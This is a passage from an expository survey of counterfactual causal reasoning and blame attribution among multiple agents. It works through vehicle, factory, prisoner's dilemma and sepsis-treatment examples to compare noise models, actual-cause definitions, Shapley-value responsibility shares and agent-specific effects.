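More data will not help, because no crossing takes place both by day and at night. An experimenter who chose the time of day at random would measure the 80 and the 60 more precisely but learn nothing about *n*. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) calls a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in any two structural causal models with the same arrows and the same distribution of observed data. The answer here is not identifiable, because the three rows of the table are models with the same arrows and data but different answers. The paper also shows that data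 alone, even from experiments, do not identify the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions.

The choice of row can decide a question of blame. Suppose the vehicle failed to yield at night and hurt somebody. It fails at night under 40 of the noise values, and it yields by day under 80 − *n* of those, so the chance that it would have yielded by day is between 0.5 and 1. That chance is 0.8 with independent draws and exactly 0.5 with noise monotonicity. A court that asks whether the accident would, more likely than not, have been avoided in daylight should therefore answer "yes" under independent draws and "no" under noise monotonicity, on the same evidence.

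### Fresh draws or a single dial

The 0.6 follows from the independent draws that Hammond and colleagues use in structural causal games. An analyst who assumes that agents are rational knows how likely each action is, but not how the agent turns randomness into a choice, which it can usually do in infinitely many ways. With separate draws for day and night, what the vehicle drew by day carries no information about what it would have drawn at night, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.6, the same as if nobody had seen it yield. Hammond and colleagues present this as one simple construction among many and concede that the choice of construction can affect the answers.

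Each rule also has its own separate draw. Suppose a vehicle yielded, and an update would have raised its chance of yielding by day from 0.8 to 0.81. With separate draws, the chance that it would still have yielded with the update is only 0.81. The slightly more cautious rule would therefore have had almost one chance in five of turning a success into a failure, which is hard to believe of most real vehicles.

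Under noise monotonicity, a vehicle that yielded at night would certainly have yielded by day. The assumption is that, in every situation, a larger noise value never moves the outcome down a fixed ordering, here from "yields" to "fails to yield". The noise is like a dial set at random between 0 and 1. The vehicle yields by day if the dial is above 0.2 and at night if it is above 0.4, so any setting that makes it yield at night also makes it yield by day. If the vehicle yielded by day, the dial was between 0.2 and 1. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.4, so the probability that it would also have yielded at night is 0.75.

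Triantafyllou and colleagues derive a formula that turns such assumptions into numbers. For an outcome *X* in two situations, the chance that it would be *x*₁ in the first and *x*₂ in the second is

max(0, min P(*X* ≤ *xᵢ* | situation *i*) − max P(*X* < *xᵢ* | situation *i*))

where the minimum and maximum run over the two situations and the inequalities refer to the ordering. For a vehicle that yields both times, P(*X* ≤ *xᵢ*) is 1 in each situation, and P(*X* < *xᵢ*), the chance of failing to yield, is 0.2 by day and 0.4 at night. The formula gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and dividing by the 0.8 chance of yielding by day gives 0.75. If all variables are noise-monotonic and their noise terms are independent of one another, the same approach identifies the counterfactual effects that Triantafyllou and colleagues study.

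They also prove that, for any system of the kind they consider and any choice of orderings, a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the system's probabilities. So observed behaviour never conflicts with the assumption, but it also can't show that the assumption is true or which ordering is right.

With only two outcomes, the choice of ordering doesn't matter, because the formula gives the same value for an ordering and its reverse. With three outcomes, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the vehicle can proceed, slow down or stop, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by day and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at night. It slowed by day, and we want to know whether it would have slowed at night. If we order the actions from least to most cautious, the dial was between 0.2 and 0.5. At night the vehicle proceeds when the dial is below 0.4 and slows when it is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the chance that it would have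 slowed is one third. If we instead put slowing first in the ordering, the vehicle slows whenever the dial is below 0.3, by day or at night, so it would certainly have slowed.

Triantafyllou and colleagues test the effect of wrong orderings in a simulation where six agents move up, down or straight on through a network. Because they built the simulation, they know the true ordering and can measure the error. Some wrong orderings made the estimates much less accurate, but the exact reverse of the true ordering reduced accuracy only slightly. The formula is symmetric, so in theory the reverse ordering causes no error, and the small error they measured probably came from estimating with a limited number of samples.

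### Options without an order

Often the options have no natural order, as when a clinician picks one of eight treatments. The Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019, does not need one. Each option gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution because the agent then chooses each option with exactly its given probability. To find out what the agent would have done in another situation, the analyst uses the actual choice to infer what the random numbers may have been, then keeps those numbers and replaces the probabilities with those of the other situation.

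This again gives 0.75 for the vehicle that either yields or fails to yield. For the vehicle that slowed, the chance of slowing both by day and at night is 1 divided by a sum with one term per option. Each term is the ratio of the option's probability to the probability of slowing, by day or at night, whichever ratio is larger. The terms are 4/3 for proceeding, 1 for slowing and 5/3 for stopping, which add up to 4. The chance of slowing both times is therefore 1/4, and dividing this by the 0.3 chance of slowing by day gives a 5/6 chance that the vehicle would also have slowed at night.

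The model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. An agent that chose one option would have switched to another only if the other had become more likely relative to the first. At night, stopping is less likely relative to slowing than by day, so the vehicle that slowed would not have stopped, though it might have proceeded. Stability is a reasonable restriction, but Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for identification. In this example, stability alone allows any probability of slowing from 1/3 to 1. The figure of 5/6 comes from the Gumbel distribution, which is mathematically convenient but has no evidence in its favour here.

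The best guide to choosing a model is what the noise stands for. If the vehicle's software draws a new random number at every decision for no reason connected with the scene, independent draws are natural. If the noise is really something the records omit, such as how clearly the pedestrian stood out from the background, a dial makes more sense, since a pedestrian who is easy to see in the dark is easy to see by day. If the software stores its random numbers, an engineer can rerun the crossing with night-time images and get a definite answer. But that answer depends partly on accidents of programming, because two programs with identical probabilities may list their options in a different order and respond differently to the same number. (The random choice of words in a language model's output raises the same difficulty, to which a later section returns.)

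### Reporting a range

An analyst with no good reason to prefer one model can report the whole range of answers. Suppose the observed outcome had probability *p*, and the outcome of interest has probability *q* in the imagined situation. Given what was observed, the chance that the outcome of interest would have occurred lies between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)/*p* and min(*p*, *q*)/*p*. For the vehicle, these bounds are 0.5 and 0.75.

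The range is narrow when an agent is nearly predictable. For example, a vehicle might yield 99 per cent of the time by day and 95 per cent at night. If it yielded on one occasion by day, the probability that it would have yielded had it been night is between about 0.949 and 0.960, so the choice of noise model makes little difference. A wide range can also be enough if every value in it leads to the same decision.

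For the vehicle that slowed, however, the formula gives a range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative until the analyst adds an assumption such as counterfactual stability. The ratio between the upper and lower bounds also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose the first vehicle yielded at five crossings by day, with independent noise at each. The chance that it would have yielded at all five at night is between 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 and 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, so the upper bound is about eight times the lower one, compared with 1.5 times for a single crossing. Agents that interact over many rounds make many such decisions, so studies of long episodes tend to pick one model of the noise and test how much the results depend on it.

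### Acting on an inclination

In all these examples, the noise behind an agent's choice affects nothing else, but whatever prompts a person's choice often affects other things too. For example, a driver may brake on a hunch because of something in the scene that they couldn't name but that also makes an accident more likely. The hunch then contains information about the outcome, and the driver might do well to use it. *Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) brings this kind of information into game theory. Its models are called causal games, a name Hammond and colleagues use for something different.

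Each agent in these games has an inclination, the action it is about to take when it has finished deliberating. It can follow the inclination, or override it by choosing as if the inclination did not exist, as players do in ordinary game theory. It can also condition on the inclination by noticing it and then applying a rule such as "do the opposite".

Maiti and colleagues illustrate the last option with a casino example from earlier work on single agents. A gambler leans towards one of two slot machines depending on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, and the casino lowers the payout on that machine. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win 30 per cent of the time, the legal minimum. If the hidden factors are equally likely, gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time (the paper prints 10), and those who do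 the opposite win 45 per cent. The inspectors' experiment is sound, but it can't detect the trick because random assignment removes the connection between the gambler's inclination and the machine played.

### Two environments that look alike

With two agents, whether to trust an inclination becomes a strategic question. In Maiti and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's circumstances, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, are favourable with probability 0.4. The prisoners can't observe these circumstances, but their inclinations respond to them. In the first environment, both prisoners read their circumstances correctly, so they are inclined to stay silent when things are favourable and to betray when they are not. In the second, both misread them and have the opposite inclinations.

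If the prisoners ignore their inclinations, the two environments are indistinguishable. Each prisoner averages −1 if both stay silent and −1.9 if both betray. If only one betrays, that one averages −0.5 and the other −7. Mutual betrayal is then the only equilibrium. But if both follow their inclinations, each averages 0 in the first environment and about −2.4 in the second, which is better than the equilibrium's −1.9 in the first and worse in the second. The prisoners cannot learn which environment they are in from any experiment that assigns choices at random.

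Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, repeat this game over many rounds, with new circumstances each time, and report average payoffs per round. They include tit-for-tat, which stays silent at first and then copies the other player's last choice. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 each in both environments, and tit-for-tat against constant betrayal yields −1.9 for each. Against a player who follows inclination, tit-for-tat averages −3.56 in the first environment and its opponent −0.08. In the second, tit-for-tat averages −1.56 and its opponent −4.28. In the first environment, the player who follows inclination betrays six times in ten, always when its own circumstances favor betrayal. Tit-for-tat betrays equally often but one round later, under new circumstances.

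The table gives a player's average payoff in a single round of the second environment. Swapping the labels "follow" and "do the opposite" in both the rows and the columns gives the table for the first environment.

| Player's choice | Other follows inclination | Other stays silent | Other betrays | Other does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow inclination | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| Stay silent | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
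| Betray | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Do the opposite | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual betrayal is no longer an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent betrays can improve from −1.9 to 0 by doing the opposite of its inclination. If both players do the opposite of their inclinations, each gets 0, and neither can gain by changing alone. Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) explain in *Learning in Causal Markov Games* that this works because reversing a consistently wrong reading of the circumstances produces the same actions as a correct reading.

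Both papers call rules such as "do the opposite" counterfactual strategies. The name refers to how an agent chooses in the present, not to an analyst's question about the past. A prisoner who feels inclined to betray asks what would follow from staying silent instead, and can then stay silent and find out. The vehicle question instead starts from what the vehicle did by day and asks about a night-time crossing that never took place. A prisoner can learn the value of a counterfactual strategy by experiment, noting the inclination each time, choosing at random and recording the payoff, but no such experiment would reveal *n* for the vehicle.

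### When more options do harm

Being able to condition on its inclination never makes a single agent worse off, since it can still follow or override that inclination, but it can make an agent worse off when there are several. In another game by Maiti and colleagues, the first player gets 0 in equilibrium if it can only follow or override its inclination. If it can also do the opposite of its inclination, that becomes its best choice whatever the second player does. The second player anticipates this and stops following its own inclination, and both end up with −1.

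Maiti and colleagues therefore add a first stage in which agents choose which ways of acting to keep available. Each combination of choices gives the payoff of an equilibrium in the game that remains. A causal Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game left after agents make equilibrium choices in the first stage. In the example, the first player gives up conditioning and gets 0. This works only if the second player is convinced that the first player can no longer condition. If she suspects that the first player might still do the opposite, she has reason to stop following her inclination, and the benefit disappears.

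*Learning in Causal Markov Games*, by Maiti and Bareinboim, also uses the term "causal Nash equilibrium" but leaves out the first stage. It defines the equilibrium as a set of rules, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by switching rules alone. A rule may depend on the agent's own inclination. Applied to the options in this example, this definition selects the outcome worth −1 to each player. The two definitions agree on the prisoner's dilemma, where both retain the best use of inclination.

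Maiti and colleagues prove that, if the first stage has an equilibrium without randomisation, no agent gains by changing its own choice of layer. This is the main theorem in favour of causal strategies, but it is weaker than their claim that these strategies dominate those of standard game theory. Agents who use their inclinations don't always do better than agents who don't, as the example with the −1 shows.

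### The dispute with earlier causal games

Maiti and colleagues criticise the framework of Hammond and colleagues. A structural causal game leaves decisions open until agents choose strategies, so it does not define what an agent would do by inclination, or what it would mean to follow or oppose that inclination. It also gives every variable its own independent noise term, which rules out a hidden factor that affects both an agent's choice and its payoff. Maiti and colleagues argue that adding a default action would not help, because nothing determines which default to add and an agent can't base a choice on factors it doesn't observe. Finally, the three-step procedure for counterfactuals defines what an answer means, but it requires the distribution of the noise, which nobody knows in practice, and it does not show that the answer can be estimated from data.

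The last point is correct, as the vehicle example illustrates. Hammond and colleagues concede much of it, writing that different functions can yield the same behaviour but different counterfactuals. They also call independent noise a simplifying assumption, so the criticism of that assumption is about how much it excludes.

One of the examples against them does not work as printed. Maiti and colleagues describe an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, without hidden circumstances, in which the prisoners are inclined to stay silent with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in another. From the payoffs given, following these inclinations yields about −1.50 in the first case and −2.60 in the second (the paper prints −1.46 and −2.5). The first is better than the equilibrium payoff of −1.9 and the second is worse, as they claim. But they add that prisoners in the second case could reach −1.46 by acting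 against their inclinations. Doing so would leave the probability of silence at 0.5, so they would still get −2.60. Conditioning on an inclination is useful only if the inclination carries information, as it does in the main version of the dilemma but not in this one.

The objection about inclinations is harder to assess, because a modeller can represent inclinations in the older framework. The prisoners' circumstances become chance variables that neither prisoner observes, just as the firm in the hiring game does not observe the worker's temperament. Each prisoner's inclination is also a chance variable, with one arrow from the circumstances and another into that prisoner's decision. Following, overriding and opposing the inclination are then ordinary decision rules, and none requires a prisoner to see anything hidden. Maiti and colleagues maintain that adding machinery that mimics their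 games would turn the older framework into theirs.

They similarly concede that, in ordinary game theory, one could write out all the ways of using an inclination as a larger table of actions, like the one above. But they argue that nobody could fill in such a table without a causal model, and that the table would not show whether an agent can carry out the actions in it. The learning procedure in Maiti and Bareinboim also uses ordinary game theory. At each step it solves a Bayesian game, the standard model of players with private information, in which each agent's private information is its own inclination.

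## Which agent is responsible for a bad outcome?

The simplest test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened without the agent's action. Courts use this test, which lawyers call the but-for test. It works well for a lone careless driver, but it can fail when several agents are involved.

Suppose two factories each release a tank of solvent into a river on the same night, and either tank alone is enough to kill all the fish. If just one factory had kept its tank shut, the fish would still have died. So under the but-for test, neither factory is responsible, even though each released enough solvent to kill all the fish.

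Now suppose the factories share an outlet that can take only one tank a night, and the second factory uses it whenever the first does not. The first factory releases its tank and the fish die. If it had held back, the second would have released its own tank and the fish would still have died. Under the but-for test, no one is responsible in this case either, even though the first factory's solvent killed the fish.

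### What counts as a cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that covers both cases. It concerns particular events, such as the death of these fish, and not general truths about solvents. Kerkhove and colleagues use a modified version from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, in which an action or combination of actions is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

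1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if the action had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is one for which the set in the second condition can be empty.

In the shared-outlet case, only the first factory released its tank. If we imagine that it had held back too, while keeping the second factory's action fixed, the fish live, so the first factory's release is a cause. The second factory's decision not to release its tank is not a cause, because changing it would only have added solvent. When both factories release their tanks, changing just one action still leaves more than enough solvent in the river to kill the fish. The fish live only if we change both actions, so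 the two releases together are the cause, and each is a part of it.

The second factory's rule was to use the outlet whenever it was free, so holding its action fixed contradicts that rule. The pricing example had the same choice between fixing a rival's price and fixing its rule. Here, fixing the action means that the first factory caused the deaths even though it could not have prevented them by acting alone. Someone who wants to know what killed the fish will find that acceptable, but a regulator deciding which factory to inspect may care more about what each one could have prevented.

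The definition also doesn't measure how much responsibility each part of a cause carries. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's action makes the difference. When both factories release their tanks, one other change is needed, so each has a degree of 1/2.

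### Checking causes as strategies

Some researchers hold agents responsible for what they caused, and others for what they had a strategy to prevent. Kerkhove and colleagues connect these two views by turning a causal model into a game, which they call a causal concurrent game structure. Each agent controls one variable and acts by choosing its value. Agents move in the order in which the variables influence one another. Each move is an intervention, so every complete play corresponds to the causal model with the agents' variables set to the chosen values. If every agent chooses the value given by its variable's equation, the play reproduces what actually happened.

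Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver brakes for an obstacle if they are paying attention. The detector signals when there is an obstacle. The assistant brakes if it receives a signal or the driver brakes. The car crashes only if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. In this case, there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, but the detector signals, the assistant brakes and the car stops safely.

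The driver and the detector move first, which gives four combinations, and the assistant then has two options in each. Counting the starting point, the game has 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states. If the detector stays silent while the others follow their equations, neither the driver nor the assistant brakes, and the car crashes. The signal is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome, and so is the assistant's braking.

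When the driver is attentive, the same model has the two-tanks problem. The driver and the assistant both brake, and either one braking would have prevented a crash. No single agent could have made the car crash by acting differently, but the driver and the assistant together could have, and so could the driver and the detector.

Kerkhove and colleagues prove that if a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group has a strategy in this game that leads to a different outcome, provided everyone else follows the equations. To extend the result to causes that require holding other variables fixed, the analyst must either build the fixed values into the game or add the agents who control those variables to the group.

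They also state the converse, that a group with such a strategy is a cause, but their proof doesn't check the third condition of the definition. In the distracted driver example, the detector and the assistant together have a strategy that makes the car crash, but their joint action isn't a cause of the safe outcome because each is a cause alone. An analyst who searches the game for strategies will therefore find groups with unnecessary members and must remove those members.

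Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Each game covers one set of background facts, such as a distracted driver and an obstacle, so an analyst who is unsure of the facts has to build several games. The method requires a deterministic model without loops. The analyst must also know in advance which variables to hold fixed, except for but-for causes.

### Dividing a group's blame

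An agent can cause harm without deserving blame. The factory managers, for example, may have had good reason to think the solvent was harmless. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Meir Friedenberg and Halpern measure blame relative to beliefs, which they represent as probabilities over possible causal models. They first assign blame to groups, because a group can often prevent what none of its members could prevent alone, and then divide it among the members.

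Suppose both managers thought there was a 0.3 chance that the solvent was deadly, in which case one tank would be enough. Neither could have reduced the risk alone, because the other factory was releasing its tank. Together they could have reduced it by 0.3, so the pair's blameworthiness is 0.3, ignoring the cost of holding back.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide this total with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. An agent's share is the average amount it adds to what the group can achieve when agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining. Here the first manager to join adds nothing and the second adds 0.3. Each manager comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.15.

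### Two cars on ice

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to agents that act at random in an uncertain environment. In its main example, two automated vehicles approach a junction on an icy road and crash unless at least one of them stops. A vehicle that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first vehicle and 0.6 for the second. Neither brakes, so they crash.

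For each group of vehicles, Mu and Najib keep the group's behaviour as it was and suppose that every agent outside the group does its best to prevent the crash.

| Vehicles that behave as they did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| First only | Second brakes | 0.6 |
| Second only | First brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

If *v*(*J*) is the probability in the row for group *J* and there are *n* agents, agent *i*'s responsibility is

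Σ [ |*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *i*) − *v*(*J*) ]

where the sum runs over all groups that don't contain *i*. The factor in front is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of *J* come before *i*. With two vehicles, each order has weight 1/2:

- The first vehicle adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second. Its share is 0.64.
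- The second vehicle adds 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 if it joins first and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it joins second. Its share is 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the vehicles would have crashed even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to neither vehicle. The first vehicle has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

A simpler method would be to change one vehicle's behaviour at a time. If only the first had braked, the probability of a crash would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, a difference of 0.8. If only the second had braked, it would have fallen to 0.6, a difference of 0.4. These differences add up to 1.2, which is more than the 0.88 reduction if both had braked. The sum is too high because it counts twice the cases where either vehicle's braking would have been enough to prevent the crash, which have probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The Shapley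 value splits this overlap equally, subtracting 0.16 from each difference to give 0.64 and 0.24.

### Rules and particular crashes

Mu and Najib's measure applies to the agents' strategies, while the Halpern-Pearl definition applies to what the agents actually did. In the shared outlet example, the second factory's rule guarantees that the fish die, whatever the first factory does. Each factory is therefore responsible to degree 1/2 by Mu and Najib's measure, even though the second released nothing. Only the first factory's release is a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

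A measure based on strategies also leaves out evidence about the particular event. Suppose the first vehicle always brakes and the second never does, so they crash with probability 0.2. If both had braked, the probability would have been 0.12. The first vehicle's responsibility is 0 and the second's is 0.08. But if they have in fact crashed, we know that the first vehicle slid, and that the second would have stopped with probability 0.4 if it had braked. The 0.08 is this 0.4 multiplied by the 0.2 probability of a crash. A court judging an actual crash would want the 0.4, and a regulator reviewing the vehicles' software might prefer the 0.08.

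### Should we assume that the others do their best?

The Shapley value is the same whether we suppose that everyone outside a group tried hard to prevent the crash, or ask how much the group could have reduced the risk while everyone outside it behaved as they actually did. The first vehicle alone could have reduced the risk by 0.8, the second alone by 0.4 and both together by 0.88. Averaging over the two orders again gives 0.64 and 0.24. The assumption about outsiders, which may seem odd, therefore amounts to assuming that agents who change their behaviour do so in the best possible way, in perfect coordination and regardless of what they give up.

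The shares depend heavily on that standard. If agents outside the group brake only half the time, the probabilities in the table become 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48, and the vehicles' responsibility falls to 0.36 and 0.16. Much of the crash risk then counts as normal and is not assigned to any agent.

A more serious problem appears when we add an attendant who could have closed the junction but left it open. Closing it would certainly have prevented the crash. Mu and Najib's formula gives the attendant about 0.51 of the responsibility, the first vehicle 0.35 and the second 0.15. This person gets the largest share whether it was their job to watch the junction or they just happened to be standing near the barrier. The formula accounts for each agent's power to prevent the outcome, but not for whether they had a duty to do so or what they would have had to sacrifice.

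Better equipment can also increase an agent's responsibility. If the second vehicle's brakes had been perfect, its share would have been 0.6 instead of 0.24, and the first vehicle's would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.4. Mu and Najib consider this reasonable, since an agent that could have avoided the crash entirely has less excuse for failing to do so. But it also means that an owner who lets the brakes wear out reduces the vehicle's responsibility for not braking. To avoid rewarding neglect, the analyst would have to include maintenance as an earlier decision in the game.

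Mu and Najib show that their shares of responsibility always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets nothing. An agent's responsibility can fall when we widen the outcome, although they claim that it never does if the wider outcome is avoidable. Suppose a single vehicle always crashes if it speeds, and if it drives slowly it never crashes but is late nine times in ten. If it speeds, its responsibility for crashing is 1, but its responsibility for "crashing or being late" is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because driving slowly would probably have led to that outcome too.

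A computer can calculate an agent's share using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but the calculation may still take a very long time. With 20 agents, the sum for one agent runs over 2¹⁹ = 524,288 groups, and each requires finding the outsiders' best efforts. Mu and Najib also add responsibility to a formal logic for statements about what groups of agents can achieve. They prove that checking such statements requires only polynomial memory, the same bound as for the logic without responsibility. Their results cover agents whose choices depend only on the current state.

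They then consider agents who care about responsibility and subtract a multiple of it from their payoffs. They claim that one can find equilibria of such games within the same memory bound, at least when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states. Their argument treats each group's value as linear in an agent's own probabilities, which need not be true if changing those probabilities also changes the outsiders' best efforts.

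### Effects that pass through another agent

The vehicles at the junction choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. In many other settings, agents take turns over a long period, and an action may matter mainly because of how others respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues study this by simulating treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system suggests a treatment at each step, and a clinician accepts it or chooses a different one.

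Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died, but the patient would have lived if the AI had suggested E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because E would have alarmed the clinician, who would have overridden it with a third treatment, F. In both cases the outcome depended on the AI's suggestion, but in the second case suggesting E would have saved the patient only because the clinician would have rejected it and chosen F.

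To separate these cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues define agent-specific effects, which measure the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. The clinician-specific effect requires comparing three versions of the episode with the same underlying noise.

| Version | AI's first suggestion | Clinician's actions | AI's later suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | C | As they happened | As they happened |
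| Changed | E | Whatever the clinician would have done | Whatever the AI would have suggested |
| Mixed | C | Copied from the changed version | Copied from the actual version |

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed version and the actual one. If the clinician would have overridden E with F, then in the mixed version the AI suggests C and the clinician overrides it with F. The patient lives, so the whole effect passes through the clinician. If the clinician would have accepted E, then in the mixed version the clinician accepts the AI's suggestion of C. The patient dies, so none of the effect passes through the clinician.

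An older tool, the path-specific effect, compares only two versions of events. The analyst chooses some of the arrows in a causal diagram, passes the changed value along those and the actual value along the rest. To isolate the clinician's role, the analyst could show the clinician E, let the patient's condition develop as if the AI had suggested C, and keep the AI's later suggestions as they were. But this would miss the clinician's reaction to the AI's policy, because the clinician would respond to the AI's actual later suggestions, and the AI might have made quite different ones after suggesting E.

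The path-specific effect can also miss other reactions. A clinician might ignore the AI's suggestions and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. Treatment E might have kept the patient out of that condition, so that the clinician never stepped in. The path-specific effect is still always zero, because the calculation does not let the patient's condition respond to E. Letting E affect the patient can cause the opposite error. The effect can then be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI, because it includes what E itself does to the patient. The mixed version avoids both errors by taking the clinician's actions from an episode in which everything responds to E and measuring their result in an episode where the AI suggested C.

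### The sepsis experiments

In the simulation, the clinician and the AI can each choose from eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI on a model of the patient that makes antibiotics too effective and vasopressors not effective enough, so the clinician has some reason to override it. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 controls how readily the clinician accepts the AI's suggestions.

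They generated 100 failed treatments for each level of trust and searched for single alternative actions that would probably have saved the patient. They kept 9,197, by either the AI or the clinician, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with trust at 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's actions in this set had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, most of the benefit of a different suggestion came from the clinician's response to it.

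The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, when the clinician accepted everything and had no influence on the treatment. The path-specific effect declined less clearly and stayed above zero even then. These calculations assume noise monotonicity, which may not hold in the simulator, but the pattern was similar under five other randomly chosen orderings of the variables.

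Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that agent-specific effects could reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI. An auditor could learn much of this more easily by counting how often the clinician overrides the AI. They are more useful for judging a particular failure, because they show whether a better suggestion would have helped the patient directly or only by changing what the clinician did. The clinician in these experiments is a trained program with an adjustable tendency to accept suggestions, so the results don't show how real clinicians react.

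Triantafyllou and colleagues also used the six-agent network simulation from the previous section to test how misjudging the agents' strategies affects the results. Each agent moves at random with some probability, from 0.05 for the first agent to 0.3 for the sixth, and otherwise follows a shared rule. They examined 854 alternative actions and measured the effects passing through 31 groups of agents. If their estimates of the probabilities of moving at random were off by no more than 0.05, the measured effects stayed reasonably accurate, especially when the true effect was small.

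### Separating the agents from the environment

An action can also affect the outcome through the environment, for example by changing the patient's condition. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's total effect into the effect through the agents' later actions and the effect through the environment.

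In one simulated case, treatment fails after the clinician accepts the AI's suggestion of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given antibiotics and vasopressors instead, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. If the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same, but the clinician and the AI had afterwards acted as they would have following the alternative, the probability of success would have been about 0.374. This part, 45.6 per cent of the 0.82, is attributed to the agents' later actions. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4 per cent, is attributed to the patient's condition.

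The two parts add up to the total effect because the second is defined as the total minus the first. A more obvious way to measure the environment's part would be to change the treatment at step 10 and keep all later actions as they actually were. But that result and the agents' part generally don't add up to the total, because the two may depend on each other. Suppose a new drug saves the patient only if the clinician later raises the dose, and raising the dose of the old drug achieves nothing. Each change alone has no effect, so the two measurements add up to zero even though making both changes saves the patient.

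In this case, Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula assigns the entire effect to the patient's condition. An equally valid method would calculate the environment's part first and give the agents whatever remains, which would assign the entire effect to the agents. Averaging the two methods, as the Shapley value does, would assign half to each. The figures of 45.6 and 54.4 per cent therefore depend partly on a convention, and anyone using them to assign blame should calculate the split both ways.

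### Dividing each part further

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among individual agents. For each group of agents, they measure the effect that passes through its members while all other agents take the actions they actually took, rather than the best ones they could have taken.

In the sepsis case, they suggest that one might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond to it. The clinician would then bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision at step 10, including the 19.1 per cent of the effect that passes through the clinician's own later actions. The remaining 26.5 per cent is the AI's share of the effect. Blame then depends on what an agent could have known, which Friedenberg and Halpern included from the start. The calculation doesn't establish what the clinician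 could foresee, so someone has to judge that separately.

The environment's part of the effect is divided differently, among the patient's conditions at successive steps. Each condition's share is proportional to how much knowing the chance events at that step would reduce uncertainty about the environment's part. In the sepsis case, step 13, three steps after the decision, gets almost all of it. An investigator can use these shares to see which steps matter most for predicting the result, but not to establish at which step the patient was harmed.

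Triantafyllou and colleagues also test the method in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. Two agents collect coloured objects and deliver them for rewards, following instructions from a planner built on a language model. Agents receive a random penalty for crossing some cells, which is much smaller if they are carrying an object of the same colour as the cell. In the actual episode, both agents deliver pink objects. In the changed episode, the second agent disobeys the planner and picks up a green object, and the planner then tells it to deliver the object to the green location.

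The second agent gets the entire part carried by agents. The first agent gets nothing because it behaves the same in both episodes. The planner also gets nothing, even though it responded with a new instruction that the second agent followed. The method copies the second agent's movements directly from one episode or the other, so the planner's instructions have no effect. An agent that acts only by giving instructions will always get a share of zero under this method, however bad its instructions are. This is a serious weakness for judging managers and teams of language-model agents in which one agent directs the others. A later section covers such teams.

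In the gridworld, the environment's share is spread over the four moments when the second agent crosses coloured cells in the changed episode, which are the only points where chance matters.

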